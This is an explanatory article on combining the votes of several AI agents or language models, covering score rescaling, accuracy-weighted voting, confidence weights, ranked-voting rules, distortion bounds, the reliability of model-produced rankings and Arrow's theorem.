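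The rule gives equal weight to each agent's gap between its best and worst alternatives. In the five-agent example, agent 1's gap of 2 points and agent 5's gap of 10 points both become 1. This may be fair if the agents only use the scale differently. But if agent 5 represents someone for whom A and B would be a disaster, while the others hardly care, rescaling removes the information the group most needed. An agent that rates three answers 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 gets the same influence as one that rates them 0, 0 and 10, although the difference of 0.1 may be noise. If an agent rates all answers equally, the formula divides by zero, so the developer has to decide how to handle that ballot.

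Rescaled totals also depend on which other alternatives are available. Suppose someone adds an absurd fourth answer, D, which all five agents rate 0. Nobody changes a score for A, B or C, so the raw totals for those answers stay the same. But the scores of agents 1 to 4 now span 6 points instead of 2, so rescaling shrinks the differences between their scores for the original answers. The rescaled totals become 3.83 for A, 3.60 for B and 3.67 for C. A still wins, but C is now ahead of B. Before D was added, B had 2.6 and C had 1.

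This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the group's order of two alternatives depends only on how the agents order those two. Dhillon and Mertens argue that we can't avoid such violations if we want to infer strength of preference from people's preferences alone, because to find out how strongly someone prefers B to C, we have to see how both compare with something else. They therefore drop the part of IIA that makes strength of preference irrelevant.

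*Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes another way to rescale, which makes the distance between an agent's highest score and its average score the same for every agent. *Statistical normalization methods* favours giving every agent's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, arguing that this best gives all agents an equal say. In the original five-agent example, both methods choose A, as does rescaling from 0 to 1.

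The method used to rescale the agents' scores can change the winner. Suppose agent 1 gives answer X a score of 1 and answers Y, Z and W a score of 0, while agent 2 gives Y and Z a score of 1 and X and W a score of 0. Both agents already use the full range from 0 to 1, so X, Y and Z tie with one point each. To equalise the variances instead, we divide each agent's scores by their standard deviation, which is 0.43 for agent 1 and 0.5 for agent 2. X then wins with 2.31 points, while Y and Z get 2 each. Giving agents "an equal say" can mean equalising either the range or the variance, and we can't tell from the scores alone which to choose.

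### Weighting votes by accuracy

When the question has a correct answer, we can use accuracy as the common unit instead of comparing strengths of preference. Suppose there are two possible answers, X and Y, which are equally likely beforehand, and agent *i* is right with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, whichever answer is correct. A vote for X from agent *i* is then *p<sub>i</sub>*/(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) times as likely if X is correct as if Y is. If the agents err independently, we get the odds that X is correct by multiplying these ratios for all the votes for X and dividing by the ratio for each vote for Y.

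Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each vote then has the weight

*w<sub>i</sub>* = log(*p<sub>i</sub>*/(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)),

and the answer with the higher total is more likely to be correct. With natural logarithms, an agent that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. An agent at 50% has a weight of zero because its vote tells us nothing. Below 50% the weight is negative, so a vote for X counts as evidence for Y.

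Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the formula to *K* possible answers. If an agent that errs is equally likely to pick any of the *K* − 1 wrong answers, the weight becomes

*w<sub>i</sub>* = log((*K* − 1)*p<sub>i</sub>*/(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)).

They prove that if errors are independent and only the agents' accuracies are known, no other way of combining the votes is more accurate on average. To meet the condition on wrong answers, they shuffle the answer options so that an error is equally likely to land on any wrong letter. One wrong answer may still be more tempting than another, whichever letter it has.

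If all agents are equally accurate and better than chance, their weights are equal and the formula chooses the answer with the most votes. This justifies a plain vote over repeated runs of one model, but only to the extent that their errors are independent.

Some dependence between agents does no harm, such as a tendency to be right together on easy questions and wrong together on hard ones. Ai and colleagues model this by giving each agent an ability and each question a level of ease, whose product determines the chance of a correct answer. In this model, the best weight for each agent is its ability. The developer doesn't need to know how hard a question is, because difficulty multiplies every agent's weight by the same factor. The model leaves out questions that mislead the strong agents but not the weak ones.

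### When should one agent decide?

The same formula shows when the group should delegate to a single agent. If one agent's weight exceeds the others' combined weight, the others can't outvote it even when they all agree, so the best weighted vote is a dictatorial rule that always returns that agent's answer.

Take two possible answers and three agents with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. The best agent's weight is 2.20 and the other two have 0.81 between them, so the best agent should decide alone. A majority vote is right if all three agents are right or if exactly two are:

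- All three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324.
- The best agent and one of the others are right with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432.
- Only the two weaker agents are right with probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The total is 79.2%, well below the 90% that the best agent achieves alone. When the two weaker agents agree against it, the best agent is still right four times out of five.

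If the best agent's accuracy drops to 65%, its weight falls to 0.62, less than the other two agents' combined weight of 0.81. Majority voting is then right 67.2% of the time and beats the best agent. With the other two agents each at 60% accuracy, majority voting does better whenever the best agent's accuracy is below 9/13, or about 69.2%.

The threshold rises with the number of possible answers. With four options, the agent at 90% has a weight of 3.30 and the other two have a combined weight of 3.01, so it should still decide alone. With five options the weights are equal, and with six or more the two weaker agents should outvote it when they agree. Two agents that err independently rarely pick the same wrong answer when there are many to choose from, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

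In the original example, five agents choose among three options. Agents 1 to 3 vote for A, agent 4 for B and agent 5 for C. If the first four agents are each right 60% of the time, C is the best guess only if agent 5 is right more than 93.1% of the time. This calculation doesn't use agent 5's score of 10 out of 10.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

To use these weights, a developer has to know how accurate each agent is, which normally requires questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues estimate accuracy from how often the agents agree. With two possible answers and independent errors, agents *i* and *j* agree when both are right or both are wrong. It follows that

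2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2*p<sub>i</sub>* − 1)(2*p<sub>j</sub>* − 1).

In the example with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the best agent agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. The left-hand side is therefore 0.16 for the two pairs that include the best agent, and 0.04 for the third pair. Multiplying the first two values and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2*p* − 1 for the best agent. So 2*p* − 1 is 0.8, and *p* is 90%. This calculation doesn't use the correct answers, but it does assume that the agents are better than chance and err independently.

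Ai and colleagues tested two ways of estimating the weights. One finds the accuracies that best fit the observed rates of agreement. The other combines the votes with a different rule, then uses the result as an answer key. That rule predicts each agent's vote from the answers the other agents did not give, and picks the answer whose votes most exceed the prediction. The rule gives more credit to agreement between agents that usually agree. Under the independence assumption, it gives the correct answer a larger expected lead than majority voting does, but this doesn't guarantee more correct decisions.

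The experiments used a stronger and a weaker model from each of four families (GPT, Qwen, Llama and Phi). The researchers formed 16 teams with one model from each family and tested them on three sets of questions. In UltraFeedback, the models chose the better of two responses. In MMLU, they answered four-option exam questions. For ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers by phone, they predicted whether a woman would listen to the next message. The table gives the results for the four stronger models, for which both ways of estimating the weights had the same accuracy.

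| Questions | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (56,380) | 72.21% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
| MMLU (109,820) | 89.32% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| ARMMAN (11,785) | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

The weighted vote beat majority voting by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The gain was larger on the 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four models picked the same wrong option. On these, the weighted vote was right 24.8% of the time and majority voting 17.2%. Across all 16 teams and three datasets, the first way of estimating the weights beat majority voting in 97.9% of cases and the second in 95.8%.

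The best single model still did better than the weighted vote on MMLU. Ai and colleagues exclude it from the comparison because nobody could identify it without an answer key. That is reasonable for unlabelled data, but a developer with a few hundred labelled questions could identify it. The result also conflicts with the theory. GPT-4o scored about 91% and the Qwen model about 89%, so with four options their weights were roughly 3.4 and 3.2. GPT-4o's weight was far below the sum of the others', so a properly weighted vote should have beaten it if the models' errors were independent. In a simulation with independent agents at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy, the best weights reached 94.9% on four-option questions. The real team scored lower, even though two of its members were about as accurate as the best simulated agent. Shared errors are the most likely explanation.

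Some of the largest gains over majority voting probably came from delegating decisions to a single model. On the ARMMAN data, the first way of estimating the weights scored exactly 84.30% for four teams, which all contained Phi-4 and GPT-3.5 but had varying Qwen and Llama members. We would expect this if Phi-4 had more weight than the other three combined, and so decided every case alone. For one of these teams, that was the study's biggest improvement over majority voting, which scored 70.10%. The second way of estimating the weights scored only 68.53% for the same team, probably because its stand-in answer key was wrong more than a quarter of the time. The choice of method can therefore matter a great deal when most of the agents are weak. All eight models belong to the GPT-4o generation or earlier, so the percentages may not carry over to current ones.

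### Can a model's own confidence serve as a weight?

A single accuracy figure gives an agent the same weight on every question. If the agent also reports its confidence in each answer, its weight could vary with the question. This works best when the agent is calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. With two possible answers and independent errors, a calibrated agent's weight could then be log(*c*/(1 − *c*)), where *c* is its reported confidence.

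Adding up the confidence figures themselves is simpler but can select the wrong answer. Suppose one calibrated agent votes for X with 90% confidence and two others vote for Y with 60% each. Y wins the simple sum by 1.2 to 0.9, but X wins by 2.20 to 0.81 with the logarithmic weights. An agent with 50% confidence in one of two answers is guessing, but the simple sum still adds 0.5 to the score of the answer it chose.

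The logarithmic formula is more dangerous if an agent is overconfident. An agent that reports 99% but is right only 70% of the time gets a weight of 4.60 when it should get 0.85. It can outvote five calibrated agents that are also right 70% of the time. Reporting 100% would give it an infinite weight and make it a dictator. Overconfidence does harm only when it inflates some agents' weights by a larger factor than others', because inflating every weight by the same factor leaves the order of the totals unchanged.

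Evidence on how well this works for language models is mixed. Ai and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) and Fu and colleagues (2025), in which weighting answers by confidence scores clearly improved accuracy. The second study derived confidence from the probabilities a model assigned to its output words, so it isn't evidence on whether the confidence a model states can be trusted. In *Roundtable Policy*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2025) rejected self-reported confidence because it is often miscalibrated, and based their weights on each model's past performance.

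In their system, other language models grade each agent's answers to past questions from −100 to 100 and give a margin of uncertainty. Each agent's average grades form its track record in each subject. For a new question, an aggregator model reads all the agents' answers together with these records and writes the final answer. On a test covering nine scientific subjects, the aggregator scored higher than every individual model in eight of them. In mathematics, it scored 94.8, compared with 88.8 for the best individual model. In biology, eight of the nine individual models scored higher than the aggregator.

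Despite the name "confidence-weighted consensus", no formula makes the aggregator follow the weights. The aggregator is an informed dictator that sees the models' track records, so its results don't show how well a weighted sum would have done. Language models also graded the answers, so the track records are only as reliable as those graders. A developer who wants to use stated confidence can test it more directly by collecting answers to questions with known solutions and checking how often each model is right at each confidence level. The formula can then use this observed accuracy instead of the model's stated confidence.

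## How do ranked-voting rules work, and what is lost by ignoring strength of preference?

Ranked-voting rules need no common unit for strength of preference, because agents only rank the options. The rules differ in how much of each ranking they use, and they give different results for the following profile of nine agents.

| Number of agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
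| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

### Eight rules and three winners

**Plurality** counts first places. A has four, C three and B two, so A wins, although five of the nine agents put A last.

**Instant runoff** eliminates the alternative with the fewest first-place votes and transfers each of its ballots to the next remaining alternative on that ballot. It repeats this until one alternative has a majority. Here B is eliminated first, its two ballots transfer to C, and C beats A by five to four.

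**Bucklin** voting also starts by counting first places. If no alternative has a majority, it adds second places, then third places, and so on until at least one does, and the alternative with the highest count wins. Here no alternative has the five first places needed for a majority. With second places added, B has nine, C has five and A has four, so B wins.

The **Borda** count also picks B, with 11 points against 8 each for A and C. An alternative's Borda points equal the votes it gets across all its head-to-head comparisons. B gets 11 because five agents prefer it to A and six prefer it to C. Borda points can therefore be calculated from pairwise comparisons alone, and developers often collect human ratings of model responses in this form. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of machine-learning systems that combine preferences, reports that common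 methods of training on such comparisons implement the Borda count, even when the designers meant to stay neutral about voting rules.

The other four rules also start from the head-to-head results: B beats C by 6 to 3, B beats A by 5 to 4, and C beats A by 5 to 4. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) defines Copeland and ranked pairs in terms of such results.

- **Copeland** subtracts each alternative's defeats from its victories. B scores 2, C scores 0 and A scores −2.
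- **Minimax** looks at each alternative's worst comparison. At most four agents prefer any one rival to B, against five for A and six for C. The lowest number wins, so B does.
- **Ranked pairs** sorts the head-to-head results from the largest majority to the smallest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. Nothing conflicts here, and the group's order is B C A.
- **Kemeny** goes through every possible ranking and picks the one that disagrees least with the ballots. It counts disagreements with the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders.

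Nine agents each compare three pairs of options, which gives 27 comparisons. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of them. B C A contradicts 11, B A C contradicts 12 and A B C contradicts 13, so Kemeny picks B C A. Checking every ranking is easy for a question with four options, but twenty candidate answers have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> rankings, so a developer would need a smarter search or an approximation.

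These four rules always pick the Condorcet winner if there is one, a property called Condorcet consistency. Borda and Bucklin agree with them here but can differ on other profiles. A random ballot would pick B with probability 2/9, the lowest of the three.

### When majorities form a cycle

Suppose the three agents that favour C swap their lower two choices and now report C A B. A then beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C still beats A by 5 to 4. There is no Condorcet winner, because whichever alternative the group picks, a majority prefers another one. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each agent's ranking is consistent. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

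Ranked pairs resolves the cycle in three steps:

1. It accepts A over B, the largest majority.
2. It accepts B over C. Together, these two results put A over C.
3. It discards C over A, the smallest majority, because it contradicts the order so far.

The resulting ranking is A, B, C, so A wins, but on one pair this ranking goes against a majority of five of the nine agents. Minimax and Kemeny also pick A. Copeland gives a three-way tie because each alternative has one victory and one defeat. Instant runoff still picks C. In small groups, two majorities are often the same size, so a developer who uses ranked pairs also has to choose a tie-breaking rule.

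### Rankings as noisy evidence of a true order

If the alternatives have a true order, we can ask which ranking best explains the ballots. In the model that Grossi attributes to Condorcet, all rankings are equally likely beforehand. Each agent puts each pair in the right order with the same probability *p*, which is greater than 1/2, and all these judgments are independent. If a ranking agrees with the ballots on *k* of the 27 comparisons, the likelihood of the ballots is proportional to

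*p<sup>k</sup>*(1 − *p*)<sup>27 − *k*</sup>.

This increases with *k*, so the most likely ranking is the one with the fewest disagreements, which is Kemeny's. Peyton Young pointed out this connection in 1988. (Independent judgments of pairs can form a cycle, which isn't a valid ballot, but excluding those cases changes every likelihood by the same factor.)

If *p* is 0.6, each extra agreement makes a ranking 1.5 times as likely. In the original nine-agent profile, B C A has 16 agreements and A B C has 14, so B C A is 2.25 times as likely, but its probability is only about 37%. Adding up the probabilities of the rankings that start with each alternative gives B a 61% chance of being the best, A 21% and C 18%. So C is less likely than A to be the best, even though the most likely ranking puts C above A. A developer who needs one answer should therefore estimate the best alternative directly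 instead of taking it from the most likely ranking.

Conitzer and Sandholm found no suitable pattern of errors for several rules, including Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs and Bucklin. An example shows why a Condorcet-consistent rule can't always give the best estimate of the winner. Suppose three agents report A B C and two report B C A. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B and C by 3 to 2 each. Now add six agents, two each with the ballots A C B, C B A and B A C. These six ballots are symmetric among the alternatives. If the pattern of errors doesn't favour any alternative, they multiply the likelihood that A, B or C is best by the same factor, so they can't change the estimate. But B now beats A by 6 to 5 and C by 7 to 4, so every Condorcet-consistent rule switches from A to B. Kemeny switches too, but it estimates the whole ranking, and the six ballots carry evidence about that.

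A developer rarely knows how the agents err. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose a voting rule without assuming any pattern of errors. The method repeatedly splits the voters into two random groups, applies each candidate rule to both groups, and picks the rule whose two rankings differ least on average. In experiments with simulated ballots, it found the maximum-likelihood rule when there was one. But the method favors consistency, and ten copies of one model that share a misconception will produce the same wrong ranking in both groups.

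### How much total utility can a ranking lose?

If there is no true order and the aim is the greatest total utility, a ranked rule is working with incomplete information. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of the damage in 2006, called distortion. For a rule *f*, it is the largest possible value of

(highest total utility of any alternative) / (total utility of the alternative that *f* picks),

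over all profiles and all utilities that fit them. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best total, while a distortion of 4 means that the winner may have only a quarter of it.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example with two alternatives. Half the agents prefer A, half prefer B, and the rule breaks the tie in favour of A. The agents that prefer A may be almost indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each alternative, while those that prefer B may value it at 1 and A at 0. With ten agents, B's total utility is 7.5, three times A's total of 2.5, so the distortion is at least 3. No ranked-voting rule that returns a single winner can avoid this, because the rankings are evenly split.

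If utilities were unrestricted, one agent with enormous utilities could make any ranked rule look arbitrarily bad, so most work of this kind assumes that each agent's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1. We can then work out the worst case for each possible winner in the original nine-agent profile.

- If the group picks A, the four agents that rank it first may be indifferent, valuing everything at 1/3. A's total is then 4/3, while C's can be as high as 16/3, so the ratio is 4.
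- If the group picks C, the worst ratio is 5.
- If the group picks B, the seven agents that rank it second may value it at 0, and the two that rank it first may be indifferent. B's total is then 2/3, while A's is 14/3, so the ratio is 7.

The Condorcet winner does worst on this measure and the plurality winner does best. An option that everyone ranks first or second can still do badly, because a second choice may be worth nothing, while a first choice must be worth at least 1/3.

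The same reasoning gives a general bound for plurality. With *n* agents and *m* alternatives, the plurality winner has at least *n*/*m* first places, each worth at least 1/*m*, so its total is at least *n*/*m*<sup>2</sup>. No alternative's total can exceed *n*, so the distortion is at most *m*<sup>2</sup>. Anshelevich and colleagues report that no ranked rule with a single winner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. When there are fewer agents than alternatives, *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives a distortion of order *nm*, which for three agents and ten alternatives is 30 rather than 100.

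Condorcet-consistent rules have unbounded distortion. Suppose *k* agents report the ranking A B C, another *k* report C B A, and one reports B A C. B beats both A and C by one vote, so these rules choose it. But B's total utility may be just 1/3 while A's is *k* + 1/3, a ratio of 3*k* + 1, which grows without limit as *k* increases. Borda also chooses B, so its distortion is unbounded too.

A lottery can have a lower worst-case ratio than any single choice, if we divide the best total by the lottery's average total. On the nine-agent profile, the worst ratio for a random ballot is about 2.1. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023) reports that a random ballot's distortion is of order *m*√*m* in general. The best possible lottery has distortion of order √*m*, and *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) puts the constant between 1/2 and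 2. With 100 alternatives, and ignoring constants, the distortion is 10,000 for plurality, 1,000 for a random ballot and 10 for the best lottery.

### If preferences are distances

The guarantees improve greatly if agents and alternatives are points in a space and every agent prefers closer alternatives. This describes a group choosing a meeting place, and may describe voters who judge candidates by political position. The aim is then to minimise the total distance from the agents to the winner, and the distortion is the winner's total divided by the smallest total of any alternative.

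Distances rule out many of the bad cases above because they obey the triangle inequality, under which a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Suppose a share *s* of the agents prefers the winner W to another alternative X. For each of these agents, the distance between W and X is at most twice the agent's distance to X. For each of the other agents, the distance to W is at most the distance to X plus the distance between W and X. Adding up the distances for all agents, W's total is at most (2/*s* − 1) times X's total. More than half the agents prefer a Condorcet winner in every pairwise comparison, so *s* is above 1/2 and the winner's distortion is below 3.

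In the nine-agent profile, at least five agents prefer B in each pairwise comparison, which limits B's ratio to 2.6. Only four prefer A in each of its comparisons, so its ratio can reach 3.5. This happens when B, C and the five agents that rank A last are all at the same point, and the other four agents are halfway between that point and A. If the halfway distance is 1, A's total distance is 14 and B's is 4. So B is the safer choice if preferences are distances, whereas A was safer when utilities only had to add up to 1.

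The table compares the general bounds. The fixed decider's figures follow from the definitions, and range voting has a distortion of 1 if the agents report honestly in a common unit.

| Rule | Utilities add up to 1 | Preferences are distances |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 1 | 1 |
| Plurality | order *m*<sup>2</sup> | order *m* |
| Borda | unbounded | order *m* |
| Copeland | unbounded | 5 |
| Ranked pairs | unbounded | order √*m* |
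| Best ranked rule without a lottery | order *m*<sup>2</sup> | 3 |
| Fixed decider | *m*(*n* − 1) + 1 | 2*n* − 1 |
| Random ballot | order *m*√*m* | 3 − 2/*n* |
| Best lottery | order √*m* | between 2.11264 and 2.1248 |

When there are nine agents and preferences are measured as distances, picking the deciding agent at random rather than in advance cuts the bound on distortion from 17 to 2.78. This is slightly better than any ranked rule without a lottery can guarantee. Instant runoff is not in the table. Its distortion grows very slowly with *m*, at a rate somewhere between √(log *m*) and log *m*.

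Plurality Veto is a simple rule that achieves the optimum of 3. Each alternative starts with one point for each agent that ranks it first. The agents then take turns removing a point from whichever remaining alternative they like least, until one point is left. In the nine-agent profile, if the four agents that rank A first, B second and C last go first, they remove all three of C's points and one of B's. The next four agents remove all of A's points, and B wins.

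Plurality Veto has unbounded distortion when the only constraint on each voter's utilities is that they add up to 1, so a developer who wrongly assumes that preferences reflect distances could get a very poor outcome. Gkatzelis and colleagues fixed this by first removing alternatives that too few voters rank first. Their version still has constant distortion when preferences reflect distances, and has distortion of order *m*<sup>2</sup> when utilities only have to add up to 1.

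### Recent progress on lotteries

For years, nobody knew whether a lottery could guarantee a constant below 3 for distances. The random ballot improves on 3 by only 2/*n*, which vanishes as the group grows. Moses Charikar and colleagues reached 2.753 in 2024. In 2026, *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* and a separate paper lowered the bound to 2.5. *Draw, Then Draw* lowered it to 2.1441 the same year, and *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, by Cai, Frank and colleagues, to 2.1248. No lottery can guarantee less than 2.11264, so little further improvement is possible. Cai and colleagues credit the main ideas of their analysis to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

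Their rule builds on a game in which two players each name an alternative and a randomly chosen agent picks the one it prefers. The best strategy is a lottery over the alternatives, called a maximal lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. In the cycle above, A gets 1/3, B gets 1/9 and C gets 5/9. C does well because it beats A, the alternative that beats B most heavily. Maximal lotteries alone have a distortion of 3. Cai and colleagues improve on this by changing the game so that one player draws several alternatives from its lottery and the other has to beat them all.

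A lottery can guarantee lower distortion when it uses more information from the ballots. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) collects the limits. A lottery that uses only the winner of each pairwise comparison can guarantee a distortion of 4. Using the size of each majority lowers this to 3, and using the agents' rankings of every set of three alternatives lowers it to 7/3. Collecting full rankings brings only a small further gain in the worst case.

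A lottery over many alternatives may be hard to justify to users, since it sometimes picks an answer that most agents consider bad. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, prove that two alternatives are enough to beat 3, though in general only by an extremely small amount. The gain is larger if one alternative is popular. When a share *r* of the agents ranks it first, some lottery over two alternatives has a distortion of at most

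3 − 2*r*<sup>2</sup>/(1 − *r* + *r*<sup>2</sup>).

For the nine-agent profile, A's share of 4/9 gives a distortion bound of 2.48. A lottery that picks A with probability 59% and B with probability 41% achieves this bound. Choosing B outright has a distortion of 2.6, so the lottery is only slightly better.

### What does distortion take for granted?

Distortion is one of the few measures that can compare all three families of rules, but it judges them by a utilitarian standard. Range voting scores a perfect 1 because distortion defines the best outcome as the one with the highest total utility, so the score is not evidence that this standard is right. Someone who cares most about the worst-off agent, or who thinks a majority should prevail however mild its preferences, has no reason to consider high distortion a defect.

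The measure also depends on how each agent's scores are scaled. In the opening five-agent example, the ranked rules picked A, although C had the highest raw total. If we divide each agent's scores by their sum, as the first kind of distortion requires, C still leads A by 1.98 to 1.53, so the ranked rules lose a factor of 1.29. If we instead rescale each agent's scores to run from 0 to 1, A has the highest total and the ranked rules lose nothing.

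The bounds describe worst cases, too, and those depend on agents that are nearly indifferent but always report the same order. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume instead that rankings are noisy. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and an agent that values X more than Z by Δ ranks X higher with probability

1/(1 + *e*<sup>−βΔ</sup>),

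where a higher β means less noise. With β = 5, an agent that values X more by 0.2 ranks it higher 73% of the time, and one that values X more by 1 does so over 99% of the time. The size of a majority therefore reveals something about strength of preference.

This changes which rules look best. Borda and Copeland had unbounded distortion before, but for β = 5 their distortion is now at most about 5.1, however many alternatives there are. The random ballot's distortion grows in proportion to *m*, and plurality's can also become large. The result suits language models in that their answers vary, but it holds for a very large number of agents with independent noise, and ten runs of one model may not come close to that.

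### Can language models produce reliable rankings?

A ranked-voting rule needs a complete ranking from each agent. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark of models as voters, accepts a ranking only if it contains every alternative exactly once and nothing else. Models do not always produce valid rankings. Zhao and colleagues asked ten copies of a model to rank the options in 5,700 exam questions. All ten ballots were valid on 5,572 questions for GPT-4 but on only 1,946 for Llama-3-8B, a small model. On 1,400 questions with ten options, the figures were 1,386 and 261.

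These figures make the small model look worse than it was, because one bad ballot invalidated all ten. If ballots fail independently, Llama-3-8B's 34% on the first set means that about 90% of its ballots were valid. Invalid ballots are the easiest problem to detect, so a developer could discard them or ask again, and keep the rest. The models in that study also date from 2024 or earlier.

A valid ballot may still depend on the order in which the prompt lists the alternatives. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 with people in a voting experiment and found that both the presentation order and the voting method influenced the models' outcomes. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) found that models had a strong bias towards certain positions, and that adding irrelevant alternatives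 easily changed their preferences among the original ones. *LLM-RankFusion* (2024) asked models to compare two passages at a time, in both orders, and found that they often favoured the label A or the label B regardless of which passage it stood for.

Such effects still appear in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), which measured how many of a model's pairwise comparisons must be dropped to get a consistent ranking. Presentation order made individual judgments less consistent, and small changes to the prompt altered both the outcomes and how reproducible they were.

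*Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots* (2026) studies voters whose ballots depend on the order in which they see the alternatives. It finds that a ranked rule can be immune to this effect only if it ignores everything except each voter's favourite, and so loses the information that rankings were meant to add. The paper assumes that voters always rank their favourite first, which is doubtful for language models because their first choice can also depend on the order. Showing each agent the alternatives in a different random order is a more practical remedy. It doesn't make any single ballot more reliable, but it stops the bias from helping the same alternative every time.

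Repeating a question also changes some answers. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a language model twice recommended a political party to each of 6,022 survey respondents. It named the same party both times in 85% of cases, and the overall shares of the parties hardly changed. Two full rankings can match only if their first places match, so we should expect rankings to vary at least this much on such a task. This random variation largely averages out over many runs.

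Some inconsistency does not average out. A model that compares alternatives two at a time may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so even a single agent can have a cycle instead of a ranking. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) measures how well models rank by counting these circular triads. If an agent has one underlying order and makes only random errors, and the items are evenly spaced in quality, the share of circular triads should fall roughly with the inverse square of the number of items. Cycles should then be very rare with hundreds of items.

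*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that random errors could not explain the cycles in models' preferences, which persisted when the researchers held the prompt and presentation order fixed. As the title indicates, several underlying orders predicted the models' choices better than one. A single model may therefore behave like the nine agents in the example above, who each had a consistent order but whose majority preferences formed a cycle. A developer can still turn the model's comparisons into a ballot with Kemeny or ranked pairs, but this applies a voting rule inside the agent before the group votes, and a different rule might produce a different ballot.

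## Which fairness conditions can each family meet?

Many ranked rules avoid majority cycles, but Arrow's theorem shows that any such rule must break another condition that sounds just as reasonable.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow studied rules that turn the agents' rankings into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five conditions for such a rule:

1. Universal domain: the rule works for every possible profile of rankings.
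2. Ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Unanimity (also called the weak Pareto principle): if every agent prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the collective order of A and B depends only on how the agents order A and B.
5. Non-dictatorship: there is no agent whose preferences between alternatives always prevail, whatever the others report.

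No rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of agents (two or more). With only two alternatives, majority rule meets them all.

Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except ordering. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that any rule that meets the other four conditions produces a cycle through all the alternatives for some profile. If a developer uses such a rule to rank twenty candidate answers, there may therefore be no first place, because each answer is ranked below another.

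### Why the power to decide ends up with one agent

One proof of the theorem considers coalitions of agents whose shared preferences determine the outcome. Unanimity makes the full set of agents such a coalition. The proof shows that we can keep removing members until a single agent determines the outcome.

A coalition that can decide one pair of alternatives can decide every pair. Suppose a coalition can put A above B even when everyone else prefers B. Suppose also that its members rank C A B D, while the other agents put C above A, and B above both A and D. The collective ranking must have C above A and B above D because everyone agrees on those pairs, and it has A above B because the coalition can force it. So C is above D. The other agents could have ordered C and D either way, and by IIA the collective order of C and D depends only on how each agent orders those two. The coalition therefore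 decides between C and D however the others rank them. The lecture slides *Elegant proof of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* call this step field expansion. A similar argument covers pairs that include A or B.

Next, we split a coalition that has this power into two parts and give the agents these rankings:

| Agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First part of the coalition | A B C |
| Second part of the coalition | B C A |
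| Everyone else | C A B |

The whole coalition prefers B to C, so B is above C in the collective ranking. If A is also above C, the first part has overruled everyone else on that pair, and it can therefore do the same on every pair. If A is not above C, then B must be above A, which only the second part wanted. Either way, a smaller coalition has all the power. Repeating the split leaves a single agent, who is a dictator. The theorem assumes a finite number of agents because with infinitely many the splitting might never end.

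### What each family gives up

A fixed decider meets the first four conditions and fails only the fifth. Ranked rules usually fail IIA. In the opening five-agent example, Borda chose A over B by 7 points to 6. If agents 4 and 5 both change their ballots to B C A, B beats A by 7 to 6. Both agents already preferred B to A, so no agent has changed its order of A and B. Such failures can also let agents gain by misreporting their preferences, which is the subject of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

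Plurality can also violate unanimity if a developer uses it to rank all the alternatives. When every agent reports the ranking A, B, C, B and C tie with no first-place votes, even though every agent prefers B to C.

The theorem still applies if a language model replaces the formula, because it covers any fixed mapping from rankings to a ranking. Suppose a model acting as chair reads the agents' rankings of the submitted answers and returns its own ranking, always giving the same output for the same ballots. Then either its ranking always follows the same agent's preferences or it breaks another of the conditions on some profile, but the developer can't tell in advance which condition it will break, or when.

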